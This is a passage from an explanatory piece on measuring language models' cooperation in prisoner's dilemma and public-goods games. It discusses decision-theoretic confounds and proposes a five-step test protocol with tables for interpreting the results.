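Other models assumed that a co-player who doesn't make the same choice makes the opposite one. Defecting then earns 3s + 7(1 − s), and cooperating earns more only if s is above 5/7, or about 71 percent. Kundu and colleagues' game paid 2 each for mutual cooperation and 1 each for mutual defection. If only one player defected, the defector got 3 and the cooperator got 0. With these payoffs, the two assumptions give thresholds of 50 and 75 percent, respectively.

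Neither threshold requires concern for the co-player. Kundu and colleagues found that the models' reasoning almost always mentioned their own payoff and rarely the total for both players. Cooperation with a copy is therefore weak evidence of generosity.

Defection with a copy is just as hard to interpret. Suppose s is 0.9 and the co-player otherwise defects. A model that has decided to defect should put the chance of cooperation at zero, although it would have said 90 percent had it decided to cooperate. Its stated belief looks like extreme pessimism but only reflects its decision. Philosophers have long disputed whether the model should take this connection into account when choosing. Under evidential decision theory, it should consider what its choice reveals about the other player. Causal decision theory considers only what the choice brings about, and so recommends defecting even against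 a perfect copy. GPT-5.4 mini tended to reason causally, so its defections may reflect its decision theory more than its preferences.

The word "similar" by itself also affected cooperation. Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 and Qwen 3.5 sometimes cooperated after reading only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable. When the score supposedly came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls, only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 identified the score as noise, and they still cooperated about 25 and 67 percent of the time, respectively, when it was 100 percent.

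Groups of identical players also complicate the additive formula. In groups without anchors, all ten of Hu and colleagues' players were the same model, run without randomness. If they all expect 0.45 and all contribute 0.60, the belief error is −0.15 and the deviation is +0.15. The model looks both cynical and generous, but the two numbers always sum to zero because identical players contribute identical amounts.

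### A protocol for models

Together, these studies suggest a test that relies mainly on choices and uses predictions to interpret them. The test builds on the earlier rules for neutral labels, varied wording and repeated conversations.

1. **Ordinary play.** Have the model play the one-shot game without asking for a prediction. Use recorded moves of people or of other models as co-players, and say so in the prompt.
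2. **Predictions.** In separate conversations, ask how likely the co-player is to cooperate. If the co-player might be a copy, ask once on the assumption that the model cooperates and once on the assumption that it defects.
3. **Known moves.** Tell the model that the co-player has already cooperated, or has already defected, and let it choose.
4. **Shifted expectations.** Repeat the earlier test with randomly drawn pools of ten players, using pools with three, five, seven and nine cooperators. Ask for a prediction in some of the conversations to check that the model believes the news.
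5. **Controls.** Add one game in which cooperating pays whatever the other does, and one in which it costs points and helps nobody.

The model's choices alone are then enough to divide up the defection rate. Suppose 70 percent of the real co-players cooperate, and the model defects in 60 percent of ordinary games. Suppose also that it defects 45 percent of the time when it knows that 70 percent cooperate, and 25 percent of the time when it knows that the co-player has cooperated.

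| Part of the 60 percent | Size | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary play minus accurate pool (60 − 45) | 15 points | Pessimism that accurate information removes |
| Accurate pool minus known cooperation (45 − 25) | 20 points | Caution about a real risk of defection |
| Known cooperation | 25 points | Unwillingness at these payoffs |

Unlike the additive formula, this split does not assume that the model matches what it expects its co-player to do. It does assume that a model responds to a move already made as it would to a prediction it was certain of, but some models may cooperate more with a co-player who has visibly gone first. The first two parts can also be negative. For example, an altruist with a weight of 0.5 defects more after good news, and an overly optimistic conditional cooperator defects more after accurate news.

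For a model that behaves fairly consistently, the pattern across the tests matters more than the exact percentages.

| Ordinary play and prediction | With a known cooperator | As the pool improves | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defects, predicts cooperation | Defects | Still defects | Unwilling |
| Defects, predicts defection | Defects | Still defects | Unwilling, and the low prediction makes no difference |
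| Defects, predicts defection | Cooperates | Cooperates more | Held back by its expectations, which are pessimistic only if real co-players cooperate more than it predicts |
| Defects, predicts cooperation | Cooperates | Cooperates more | Has a threshold above its prediction, or acts on a lower belief than it states |
| Defects, predicts defection | Cooperates | Still defects | Doubts the news, or needs near-certainty |
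| Cooperates, whatever it predicts | Cooperates, also with a known defector | No change | Altruistic, or following a default if it also pays when this helps nobody |
| The two conditional predictions differ widely | Any | Any | Sees its own choice as evidence about the co-player, so repeat the test with recorded moves by others |

The available data suggest that o3-mini and o4-mini fit the second row. GPT-5.2 seems to fit the first, but de Melo and colleagues did not test it against a known move. One could do this by telling it, in round 20, that its partner has already chosen green.
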